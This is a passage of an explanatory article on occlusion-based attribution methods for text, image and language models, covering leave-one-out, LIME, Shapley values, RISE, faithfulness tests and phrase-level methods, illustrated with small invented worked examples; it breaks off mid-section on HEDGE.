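# Occlusion-based explanations for text and image models: removing inputs and defining unintended bias

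## Classifiers, attribution scores and the idea of removing an input

An occlusion-based explanation explains a single output of a machine-learning model by removing part of the input and running the model again. Suppose a program that sorts film reviews labels a review negative with 95 percent confidence, but its confidence falls to 50 percent when the word "dull" is removed. The word then gets a high score. If the confidence stayed at 95 percent, the score would be zero. The procedure for photographs is much the same, except that a black or grey square usually covers the region being tested, because pixels cannot simply be deleted from a picture.

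In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 explanation methods based on the idea of removing an input. They identify this idea with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which tests whether something matters by comparing a case where it is present with an otherwise identical case where it is absent. Most of the difficulty lies in keeping the cases otherwise identical. For example, covering part of a photograph with a black square removes what was visible there but also adds a black square to the image.

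People often use these explanations to look for bias, which can be in the model or in the explanation method. A model has an unintended bias when, for example, a filter for abusive comments reacts to the word "Muslim", or an animal classifier relies on the grass instead of the cow. An explanation method is biased when its scores follow a systematic pattern that comes from how the method removes or counts inputs, not from what the model relied on. A high score on "Muslim" could come from either kind of bias.

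### What goes into a classifier and what comes out

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Here $f_c(x)$ is the probability of class $c$, and the model's prediction $\hat y$ is the class with the highest probability. A sentiment classifier may have two classes, while the standard version of ImageNet, a photograph collection used in many of this field's image experiments, has 1,000.

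Some methods use the logit, the raw score that the model computes before converting it into a probability, instead of the probability. The choice can matter because a fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.99 is a tiny difference but reduces the odds by a factor of about ten. With either score, occlusion needs only the model's outputs for chosen inputs, so it also works when the model's internals are inaccessible.

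A text classifier takes a sequence of tokens as input, $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$, where each token is a word or a piece of a word. An image is a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. Some image models first cut the grid into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and treat each patch as one token.

The image experiments mostly use two kinds of network, which differ in what they can leave out. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and computes a weighted sum of the neighbouring pixels at every position. Every pixel must have a value, and there is no value that marks a pixel as missing. A removed region must therefore be filled with something else, such as black, the average colour, noise or a blurred copy.

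A transformer takes a set of tokens, each with a code for its position, and combines information across them through a mechanism called attention. The network can still run if some tokens are dropped, and the remaining tokens keep their position codes. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) remove image regions from a transformer's input this way to avoid "missingness bias", the shift in predictions that filled-in regions cause in convolutional networks.

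### Scores for parts of an input

An attribution score is a number that represents how much one input, or a group of inputs, contributed to a given prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the output of an attribution method as a vector with one entry per feature, where a feature can be a token, a pixel or a patch. For images, researchers usually draw the vector as a heatmap over the picture. The scores are local, meaning they apply only to one prediction on one text or image, so a word that determines the prediction for one review may have no effect on the prediction for another.

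Occlusion obtains the score of a set of features $S$ by subtraction:

$$\text{score}(S) = f_{\hat y}(x) - f_{\hat y}(x \setminus S)$$

Here $x \setminus S$ is the input with $S$ deleted or covered. A negative score means that the model's confidence rose when $S was removed. When $S$ is a single feature, the procedure is called leave-one-out. LIME and Shapley values, two widely used alternatives, combine the results of many different removals.

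Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, use a heatmap to investigate why a standard image network identified a cow in a photograph of several sheep. Their method hides random parts of the image many times and averages the results into a heatmap. The heatmap for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suspect that the training data held few black sheep. The class probabilities alone would not have revealed this possible gap in the training data.

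The subtraction only makes sense if the model handles the altered input reasonably. It may not when the input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those the model was trained on, such as a photograph full of grey holes. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested a network that classified 76.68 percent of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent.

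When Hooker and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on photographs with 90 percent of the pixels removed, those networks reached 63.53 percent accuracy. Most of the information was still there, but the original network could not use it in that form. A big drop in the output can therefore come from the altered input being unlike the images the network was trained on. The experiment does not measure how large this effect is in an ordinary occlusion score, because covering one patch is far less drastic than removing 90 percent of an image.

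### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model used, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that confusing the two is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that had no part in the prediction, which they call possibly the worst case.

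Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions with explanations than without does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

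A common check on an image heatmap is whether its hottest point falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if a network recognises a car partly by the road under it, this check penalises a heatmap for correctly marking the road. This makes the check very poorly suited to finding unintended bias, because it rejects the heatmaps that show a network relying on something outside the object.

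Jacovi and Goldberg also think complete faithfulness is a "unicorn". An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it will differ from the model somewhere. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

### Tests of faithfulness

Nobody knows how much each word truly contributed to a prediction, so researchers usually test an explanation by removing words. If the words it marks as important did matter, deleting them should weaken the prediction, and keeping only those words should preserve it.

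DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this into two measures for text. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label. A rationale $r$ is a set of tokens that an explanation singles out as the evidence, and the measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_{\hat y}(x) - f_{\hat y}(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f_{\hat y}(x) - f_{\hat y}(r)$$

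where $f_{\hat y}(r)$ is the probability of the original prediction when the model receives the rationale and nothing else. High comprehensiveness is good. For sufficiency, confusingly, low is good, because a small difference means that the rationale was enough by itself. If an explanation scores every token, its top $k$ tokens serve as the rationale.

The two can disagree. Take the three-word review "terrible, not good" and an imaginary classifier with these probabilities for "negative":

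| Text the model receives | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| terrible, not good | 0.95 |
| terrible | 0.93 |
| not good | 0.90 |
| not | 0.60 |
| terrible, good | 0.55 |

As a one-word rationale, "terrible" has a very good sufficiency of 0.02 but a very poor comprehensiveness of 0.05, because the prediction barely changes when "terrible" is removed and "not good" remains. The word "not" scores worse on sufficiency, at 0.35, but better on comprehensiveness, at 0.40.

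Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between these two measures, and between each of them and a third, infidelity, which measures how well the scores predict the size of the change in output. They do not attribute the reversals to measurement error. A list of important words does not show whether the prediction depended on those words or whether the words would have been enough to produce it, and these are separate claims. That seems clearly right in the example, where both rationales are fine but support different claims.

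Both measures also depend on how many tokens count as the top. AOPC, short for "area over the perturbation curve", makes the cut-off explicit. In the version that Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, use, it is the average drop in the probability of the predicted class after deleting the top $k$ percent of words:

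$$\text{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_{\hat y_i}(x_i) - f_{\hat y_i}\big(\tilde x_i^{(k)}\big)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of texts, $\hat y_i$ is the original prediction for text $x_i$, and $\tilde x_i^{(k)}$ is that text without its top-scored words. This version of AOPC is comprehensiveness at a fixed percentage, averaged over a dataset. DeYoung and colleagues also average over several cut-offs (the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens), and they use the name AOPC for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency averaged this way. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, a 2026 study of large language models, uses cut-offs from 10 to 50 percent. AOPC figures from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

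On these measures, DeYoung and colleagues found that faithfulness and plausibility can favor different methods. They scored words in film reviews using the model's own attention weights and using LIME. Attention agreed better with the passages people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), while LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). Random scores got 0.259 for agreement and 0.058 for comprehensiveness. On two of the other datasets, LIME did better on both measures.

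For images the standard test is the deletion curve. Petsiuk and colleagues remove pixels in order of importance, most important first, and plot the probability of the predicted class as they go. If $x^{(t)}$ is the image after the top fraction $t$ of its pixels has gone, the deletion score is the area under that curve:

$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 f_{\hat y}\big(x^{(t)}\big)\,dt$$

A good heatmap makes the deletion curve fall fast, so a smaller area under it is better. The insertion curve is made by adding pixels to an empty or blurred canvas, and a larger area under it is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area.

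The choice of filler matters here too. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a network may classify an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas as a balloon, so they insert pixels into a blurred canvas. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can infer what small blurred regions contain and the aim is "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". That reasoning is a little worrying, because a filler may fool the network quickly by making the image look odd, and then the curve falls for reasons unrelated to the heatmap.

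### Retraining, and what it changes

Hooker and colleagues designed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to deal with this. They rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replace the top $t$ percent with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images:

$$\text{ROAR}(t) = \text{accuracy of } f^{(t)} \text{ on } D^{(t)}_{\text{test}}$$

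where $f^{(t)}$ is the new network and $D^{(t)}_{\text{test}}$ the altered test set. The better the ranking, the further accuracy should fall. They trained five networks for each method at each level of removal, which is expensive, and the result was sobering. Three popular methods that work from a network's gradients (how fast the output changes as each pixel changes) did no better than a random ranking.

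Retraining takes computing time and produces a different network from the one whose predictions needed explaining. The two networks may use different evidence. Redundancy is another problem, because if two regions carry the same information, removing one leaves accuracy unchanged even if the original network relied entirely on that region.

A small artificial experiment in the same paper illustrates this, perhaps more clearly than Hooker and colleagues intended. They generated data with 16 features, only four of them informative about the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the twelve uninformative ones on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy held until the four informative features began to be removed, which they count as a success for ROAR.

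But all 16 features share a common source of noise, so a linear model fitted to such data will use the twelve to subtract the noise from the four. A model retrained without the twelve can cancel the noise within the remaining four features. ROAR measures how much information about the label is permanently lost when some features are removed, which is reasonable to want to know, but it doesn't measure what an existing model relied on.

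ROAR may also have a tilt of its own: *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that it persistently favours blurry heatmaps.

Every one of these tests removes inputs, just as occlusion does. If a method scores patches by greying them out, and the deletion test also greys them out, the method can do well by finding the patches whose greying most changes the network's output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effect of altering the input, and the model must have been trained on alterations of that kind. Most published classifiers that people try to explain by occlusion were never trained on inputs with parts removed, and ROAR meets the second condition only by replacing the original model with a new one.

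## Turning removals into scores: single removal, LIME and Shapley values

The simplest way to turn a removal into a score is to subtract the model's output after the removal from its original output. LIME, Shapley values and RISE use many removals, so they need a rule for combining the results. In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe every removal-based method by three choices: how it removes features, which model output it tracks, and how it summarises the results for each feature.

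Removing features can mean setting them to zero, replacing them with a default such as grey, or averaging the output over plausible replacements. The output can be the probability of a class, its log-odds, or the model's error against the true label. These two choices give every set $K$ of features left in the input a value $v(K)$, such as the probability of "positive" for a review that keeps only those words. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ such sets, about a million for 20 words, and the summary reduces their values to $d$ scores.

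| Method | How it removes features | Output it tracks | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets them to zero | Class probability | Removes one feature or region at a time |
| LIME (for images) | Sets them to a default such as grey | Class probability | Fits a linear model to many random removals |
| KernelSHAP | Averages over values found in the data | Class probability | Estimates Shapley values |
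| RISE | Sets them to zero | Class probability | Averages the outputs for which the feature was visible |

The choices are largely interchangeable, and Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods by recombining them. When two methods disagree, the reason may therefore not be the one their names suggest. For example, LIME and KernelSHAP differ both in how they remove features and in how they summarise the results, so either could explain a difference between their heatmaps.

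### Early experiments

In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published an early general method for tabular data in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*. They removed an attribute by averaging the model's prediction over the attribute's possible values, weighted by how common each value was. They then compared this average with the original prediction. The method needed only the model's probabilities, so it worked for neural networks, support vector machines and random forests.

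Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, applied this idea to photographs. To test whether an ImageNet network located the object in a picture or relied on its surroundings, they slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

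In a photograph of a car, the strongest detector in the network's last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. A part of the network can therefore respond strongly to something that has little effect on the classification. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates objects. Three photographs are weak evidence for that, but their procedure became the standard form of occlusion for images.

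Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did the same for language, erasing words, hidden units inside the network, and single dimensions of the vectors that represent words. They tracked the correct label instead of the predicted one. If $L(x) = -\log f_c(x)$ for the correct label $c$, their score is the relative rise in $L$, averaged over examples:

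$$\text{importance}(i) = \frac{L(x \setminus \{i\}) - L(x)}{L(x)}$$

The paper prints the numerator in the opposite order, but its reported scores fit the order used here. Dividing by $L(x)$ inflates the scores of words in texts that the model already classified with high confidence. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in the paper's most accurate sentiment network. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.35 would give roughly that score, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.35 would give about 2.

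Negative scores were useful for finding errors because they mark words whose removal helps the model get the right answer. In one positive review, "skip" scored -0.83 in the phrase "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". The network had apparently learned to associate "skip" with negative film reviews. Li and colleagues also trained a second model to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the prediction, which gives a set of important words instead of a score for each.

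Their experiments on word vectors show that a large score can mean a model relies on a dimension the task does not require. In one widely used set of 50-dimensional vectors, a single dimension dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the models, another dimension became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, performance did not drop.

### Leave-one-out

The leave-one-out score of feature $i$ is $v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$, where $D$ is the full set of $d$ features. Scoring every feature takes $d + 1$ runs of the model. For a square sliding over an image, the number of runs depends on the step size. A 64-pixel square moving in 8-pixel steps has 441 positions inside a 224-pixel image.

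Take the review "not a bad film" and an invented sentiment classifier. The word "a" stays in every version, and the other three words come and go:

| Words present besides "a" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| not | 0.45 |
| bad | 0.10 |
| film | 0.50 |
| not, bad | 0.75 |
| not, film | 0.45 |
| bad, film | 0.10 |
| not, bad, film | 0.75 |

Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 0.75 - 0.10 = 0.65, "bad" a score of 0.75 - 0.45 = 0.30, and "film" a score of 0. The positive score for "bad" is correct for this sentence, because removing the word leaves "not a film" and lowers the model's probability of "positive".

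The scores add up to 0.95, although the three words together raise the probability by only 0.25, from 0.50 to 0.75. "Not" and "bad" produce the positive reading together, so removing either one destroys it, and leave-one-out assigns the whole loss to each word. When words are redundant, leave-one-out understates their effect. In the review "terrible, not good", for example, "terrible" would score only 0.05.

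### LIME

One way round this is to remove words in many different combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, do so in LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It works as follows:

1. Split the input into pieces that people can recognise. For text these are words, and for images they are superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
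2. Make many altered copies, each keeping a random selection of the pieces, and run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight $\pi = \exp(-\text{distance}^2/\sigma^2)$, so that copies close to the original count most. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which pieces are present, using only a limited number of pieces (ten in their image example).

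The scores are the weights $w_i$ of the fitted model, which minimise

$$\sum_{K} \pi(K)\Big(v(K) - w_0 - \sum_{i \in K} w_i\Big)^2$$

over the sampled copies.

How LIME picks and weights the copies can change the sign of a score. Suppose that each copy of the film review keeps each of the three words with probability $q$, that all copies count equally, and that the fit may use every word. With enough copies, the score of "bad" is

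$$0.30\,q - 0.40\,(1 - q)$$

because "bad" raises the probability by 0.30 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.40 when "not" is absent. At $q = 0.9$ the score is 0.23, and at $q = 0.5$ it is -0.05. LIME itself uses distance weights instead of a fixed $q$, but the effect is similar: a narrow $\sigma$ pulls the scores towards leave-one-out. A user who accepts the default width may not realise that it can decide whether "bad" counts for or against the prediction.

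The linear model also fits this classifier badly. At $q = 0.5$ the best fit is off by 0.175 on all eight versions, and it scores the original review at 0.575 instead of 0.75. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation, and suggest measuring the quality of the fit and showing it to the user. The choice of pieces also limits what can be explained. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", hiding superpixels cannot explain why, because the sepia tone covers the whole image.

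LIME can still reveal when a classifier relies on irrelevant words, as in the LIME paper's best-known text example. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to "Atheism". The explanation is convincing because this count comes from the data and does not depend on LIME.

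In 2016, a laptop took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 copies. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used this kind of game theory to explain single predictions, treating the features as players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized the approach under the name SHAP.

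To compute Shapley values, start with none of the words, add them one by one in some order, and note how much each word changes the output when it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Grouping together the orders in which the same set $K$ of words comes before word $i$ gives the usual formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{K \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|K|!\,(d - |K| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(K \cup \{i\}) - v(K)\big]$$

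The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $K$ arrive before $i$.

"Film" never changes the output in the example, so only the order of "not" and "bad" matters:

| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" before "bad" | -0.05 | +0.30 | 0.25 |
| "bad" before "not" | +0.65 | -0.40 | 0.25 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | -0.05 | 0.25 |

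The score for "bad" changes sign because leave-one-out removes the word only from a sentence that contains "not", where it raises the model's output. The Shapley value also counts the orders in which "bad" is added before "not", giving "a bad film". The 0.40 drop in those orders slightly outweighs the 0.30 rise when "not" is already present.

The Shapley scores add up to 0.25 because every order of adding words starts at 0.50, with no words, and ends at 0.75, with all of them. Leave-one-out removes each word separately from the full sentence, so its differences are not successive steps from 0.50 to 0.75 and need not add up to 0.25.

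Lundberg and Lee call this adding-up property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with local accuracy and two other properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent feature scores zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's score does not fall.

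The proof takes the values $v(K)$ as given, but they depend on how the method removes features. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, point out that several methods can satisfy the same supposedly defining properties and still contradict one another in practice.

Users may also not need scores that add up. If someone wants to know how deleting "bad" would change the score, leave-one-out gives the exact answer, a fall of 0.30, while the Shapley value of -0.05 would suggest a slight rise. Shapley values are better suited to dividing a total among features, such as showing how much of a patient's risk score came from each item in their record.

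Lundberg and Lee also appeal to human intuition to support Shapley values. They described a sickness score of 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither, and asked 30 people to divide the score of 2 between the two symptoms. Shapley values give each symptom 1, while leave-one-out would give each -3, since removing either one raises the score to 5. People's answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this shows that the scores are plausible, but faithfulness needs a different test.

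### Estimating Shapley values with KernelSHAP

The exact formula requires $v(K)$ for all $2^d$ sets. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes a shortcut, which is to average over a small sample of orders. Following one order from the empty input to the full one takes $d + 1$ runs of the model.

KernelSHAP instead uses the same kind of linear fit as LIME, with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived so that the fit returns Shapley values:

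$$\pi(K) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|K|}\,|K|\,(d - |K|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty input and the full input, so the fitted model must match both exactly. With 15 features, a copy that lacks one feature weighs 1,716 times as much as a copy that lacks seven. A copy with only one feature left weighs as much as a copy that lacks only one. LIME instead gives little weight to nearly empty copies because they are far from the original. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that drawing the copies in proportion to $\pi$ and weighting them equally gives the same fit.

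In the film review, all six partial versions have the same weight. The best fit that matches 0.50 for no words and 0.75 for all of them again gives 0.30, -0.05 and 0.

Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP on two decision trees, one using all 10 of its input features and the other using 3 of 100. For the same number of model runs, KernelSHAP gave more accurate estimates than sampling feature orders did. The number of runs can still be large, and they used 50,000 samples each for KernelSHAP and LIME to explain a network that classifies handwritten digits.

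### RISE

RISE needs no fitted model. The score of a feature is the average output over the randomly masked copies in which that feature was visible. For a pixel $\lambda$ and $N$ random masks $M_1, \ldots, M_N$, Petsiuk and colleagues estimate it as

$$\text{score}(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_c(x \odot M_j)\,M_j(\lambda)$$

where $x \odot M_j$ is the image multiplied pixel by pixel by the mask.

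Switching pixels off independently would create speckled images, and such tiny changes can change a network's output substantially. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw a coarse 7 by 7 grid, keep each cell with probability one half, smoothly enlarge the grid until it is slightly larger than the image, and crop it at a random offset. The masks have soft edges, so some pixels are only dimmed. They used 4,000 masks for one standard network and 8,000 for another.

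Over all eight versions of the film review, this average is 0.60 for "not", 0.425 for "bad" and 0.45 for "film". "Film" scores higher than "bad" even though it has no effect, because a word with no effect gets the average output over all eight versions, which is 0.45. Subtracting 0.45 gives scores of 0.15, -0.025 and 0. These are exactly half the Shapley values, though this relationship generally would not hold with three or more influential words. A RISE heatmap can therefore rank regions, but a warm colour alone does not show that a region raised the probability.

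Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write leave-one-out, Shapley values and RISE as weighted sums of the same outputs $v(K)$. For the invented classifier, the differences come entirely from those weights:

| Method | Runs of the model | Scores for "not", "bad", "film" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $d + 1$ | 0.65, 0.30, 0 |
| LIME | 1,000 to 50,000 in the experiments described here | Depends on the weighting |
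| Shapley values, exact | $2^d$ | 0.30, -0.05, 0 |
| KernelSHAP | Chosen by the user, up to $2^d$ | 0.30, -0.05, 0 with all versions |
| RISE | 4,000 or 8,000 | 0.60, 0.425, 0.45 |

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE, LIME and a sliding square on ImageNet photographs. On the network for which RISE used 8,000 masks, it had the best deletion score, 0.108 against 0.122 for LIME and 0.142 for the sliding square (lower is better). But LIME used only 1,000 samples, and the square had a few hundred positions. Some of RISE's advantage may come from running the model more often, and the comparison doesn't show how much.

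The amount of computation still matters for very large images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for analysing tissue images, describes RISE as computationally intensive because every mask requires a separate run of the model. It suggests coarser masks for whole microscope slides. It also describes a variant for transformers that samples which tokens to keep instead of hiding pixels.

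### Scores for generated text

A language model that writes an answer has no short list of classes, so researchers need a different output to track. A common choice is the log-probability of a response $r$ that the model has already written to a prompt $p$:

$$\log P(r \mid p) = \sum_{t} \log P(r_t \mid p, r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1})$$

To compute the log-probability of a response, researchers feed the prompt and the finished response back into the model and read off the probability of each response token. They can remove part of the prompt, keep the response fixed, and see how far the log-probability falls. The response's log-probability can serve as $v(K)$ in any of the methods above. In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues similarly made separate heatmaps for "horse" and "carriage" in an image caption by tracking the probability of each word given the image and the caption so far.

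Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score one prompt token at a time:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r \mid p \text{ with token } i \text{ unknown})}$$

With natural logarithms, a score of 2.3 means that the actual token made the response about ten times as probable. The denominator is the average probability of the response when the token is replaced by each token in the vocabulary, weighted by how well each replacement fits the rest of the prompt according to the model. In the three-choice scheme, this method is leave-one-out with removal by averaging.

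Computing the average exactly takes one run per vocabulary token at every position. GPT-2, the smallest model tested, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a 20-token prompt would take about a million runs, as many as exact Shapley values for 20 words. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which are easy to get when the model runs locally but often not through a commercial service.

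Shilpika and colleagues tried seven prompts on eight models, all tiny by current standards, with at most about 1.7 billion parameters. One prompt contained a passage about the Cassini space probe, labelled "Passage", and a question about when the probe was launched. A small Llama model gave a muddled reply. The second half of the word "Passage", which is a separate token, had a negative score, meaning that other tokens would have made the muddled reply more probable. The model's top replacement for it suggested the word "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model answered 1997.

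They infer that passages labelled this way were unusual in the model's training data. That is possible, but the experiment only shows that the model handled one label better than another.

A score of this kind applies to the exact wording of the response. If removing a token leads the model to give the same answer in different words, the original response can still become much less probable, and the token gets a high score. To check how the scores relate to what models write, Shilpika and colleagues replaced prompt tokens with likely alternatives and generated new responses. Replacing tokens with scores near zero led to less varied responses than replacing tokens with large positive or negative scores. However, they counted two responses as the same only if every token matched, so "1997" and "in 1997" would count as different answers.

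## Grouping words or regions that are not next to each other

In the review "not a bad film", the leave-one-out scores of "not" and "bad" add up to 0.95, but removing both words together costs only 0.25. A list with one score per word has no place to show this difference. The missing quantity is the interaction, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not add up to:

$$I(i,j) = f(x) - f(x \setminus \{i\}) - f(x \setminus \{j\}) + f(x \setminus \{i,j\})$$

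The interaction between "not" and "bad" is 0.75 - 0.10 - 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.70, which is the difference between the sum of their separate effects (0.95) and their joint effect (0.25). The interaction between "not" and "film" is 0.75 - 0.10 - 0.75 + 0.10 = 0. Redundant evidence gives a negative interaction. In "terrible, not good", if the classifier gives an empty review a score of 0.50, the interaction between "terrible" and "not good" is 0.95 - 0.90 - 0.93 + 0.50 = -0.38.

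The obvious remedy is to score components. A component is a set of tokens or regions that a method removes and scores as one unit, whether or not its members are adjacent. A 20-word text has over a million possible groups of words but only 210 unbroken stretches, so most early methods considered only unbroken stretches. In this example, a stretch that contains both "not" and "bad" must also include the "a" between them. Including one article does no harm, but two words at opposite ends of a paragraph can also interact, and a stretch that contains both would include every word between them.

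### Methods that join only neighbours

*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) introduced agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which builds a tree of phrases. ACD starts with single words and repeatedly extends the most promising groups by one adjacent word, or one adjacent pixel in an image. It ranks possible extensions by how much they change the group's score. For the phrase "not very good", ACD first joins "very" and "good" into a strongly positive phrase, then adds "not", which makes the whole phrase negative.

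ACD computes its scores by contextual decomposition rather than by removing inputs. This method splits each layer's output into a part $\beta$ that comes from the group and a part $\gamma$ that comes from everything else. At the last layer, the two parts add up to the network's logits, and $\beta$ is the group's score. This takes about as much computation as one ordinary forward pass but requires access to the network's internals. In a hockey photograph, ACD showed that an ImageNet network could separate "puck" from its other top answers only once the patch on the puck had merged with the patch on a player's skates.

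Singh and colleagues also ran their tree-building algorithm with occlusion scores and tested both versions on handwritten digits. They altered the images slightly to fool the network and compared the order in which pixels joined the tree before and after. The correlation was between 0.59 and 0.76 for ACD, and between 0.13 and 0.26 for occlusion. The alterations were designed to change the network's answer, so they may also have changed how it reached that answer. If they did, a faithful tree would have to change too, so the lower correlation is not necessarily a fault in occlusion.

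Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, objected that ACD's score for a phrase still depends on the words around it. To measure what two phrases gain by combining, they argued, one needs to know what each phrase contributes on its own. Their method, Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), removes a phrase $p$ in many different contexts:

1. Take the words next to the phrase, ten in their experiments, and replace them with words that a language model considers likely there.
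2. Run the classifier on the new sentence, then again with the phrase replaced by padding tokens, which are blank fillers.
3. Repeat for 20 sampled contexts and average the differences.

$$\text{SOC}(p) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{S}}\Big[s(x_{c}) - s(x_{c} \setminus p)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of sampled contexts, $x_c$ is the sentence with context $c$ around the phrase, and $s$ is the model's raw score for the class.

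For "bad" in "not a bad film", suppose that only the word in the position of "not" varies, that the language model puts "not" there once in ten samples, and that its other choices have the same effect as removing "not". With probabilities in place of raw scores, SOC gives 0.1 × 0.30 - 0.9 × 0.40 = -0.33, whereas leave-one-out gave +0.30. The SOC score reflects the usual effect of "bad" on this classifier rather than its effect in this review. That makes it a sensible starting point for a tree in which "not" later reverses the effect. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that context independence makes their scores closer to a global explanation of the model than to a local one.

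They tested SOC on BERT, a transformer pre-trained on large amounts of text and then adapted to classification. The test data was SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews in which people have also rated the individual phrases. SOC's phrase scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.66, against 0.41 for ordinary occlusion and 0.37 for ACD. Agreement with human ratings is evidence of plausibility, though, and a classifier that misread a phrase should disagree with them. (Researchers have since also used SOC scores as a training penalty to reduce bias.)

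SOC scores whatever phrases it is given. Jin and colleagues took their phrases from a grammatical parse of the sentence or from ACD's procedure, so all of them were runs of adjacent words. They also found that sampling more than a modest number of surrounding words brought little improvement, and took this as a sign that words rarely interact with distant ones. That may be true of film-review sentences, which are short, but the finding is weak evidence for other tasks.

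HEDGE, the method that Chen and colleagues built, works from the top down. It starts with the whole text and repeatedly cuts a stretch in two at the point where the interaction between the two sides is weakest. The interaction between neighbouring stretches $a$ and $b$ is an average over which other stretches $K$ are present:

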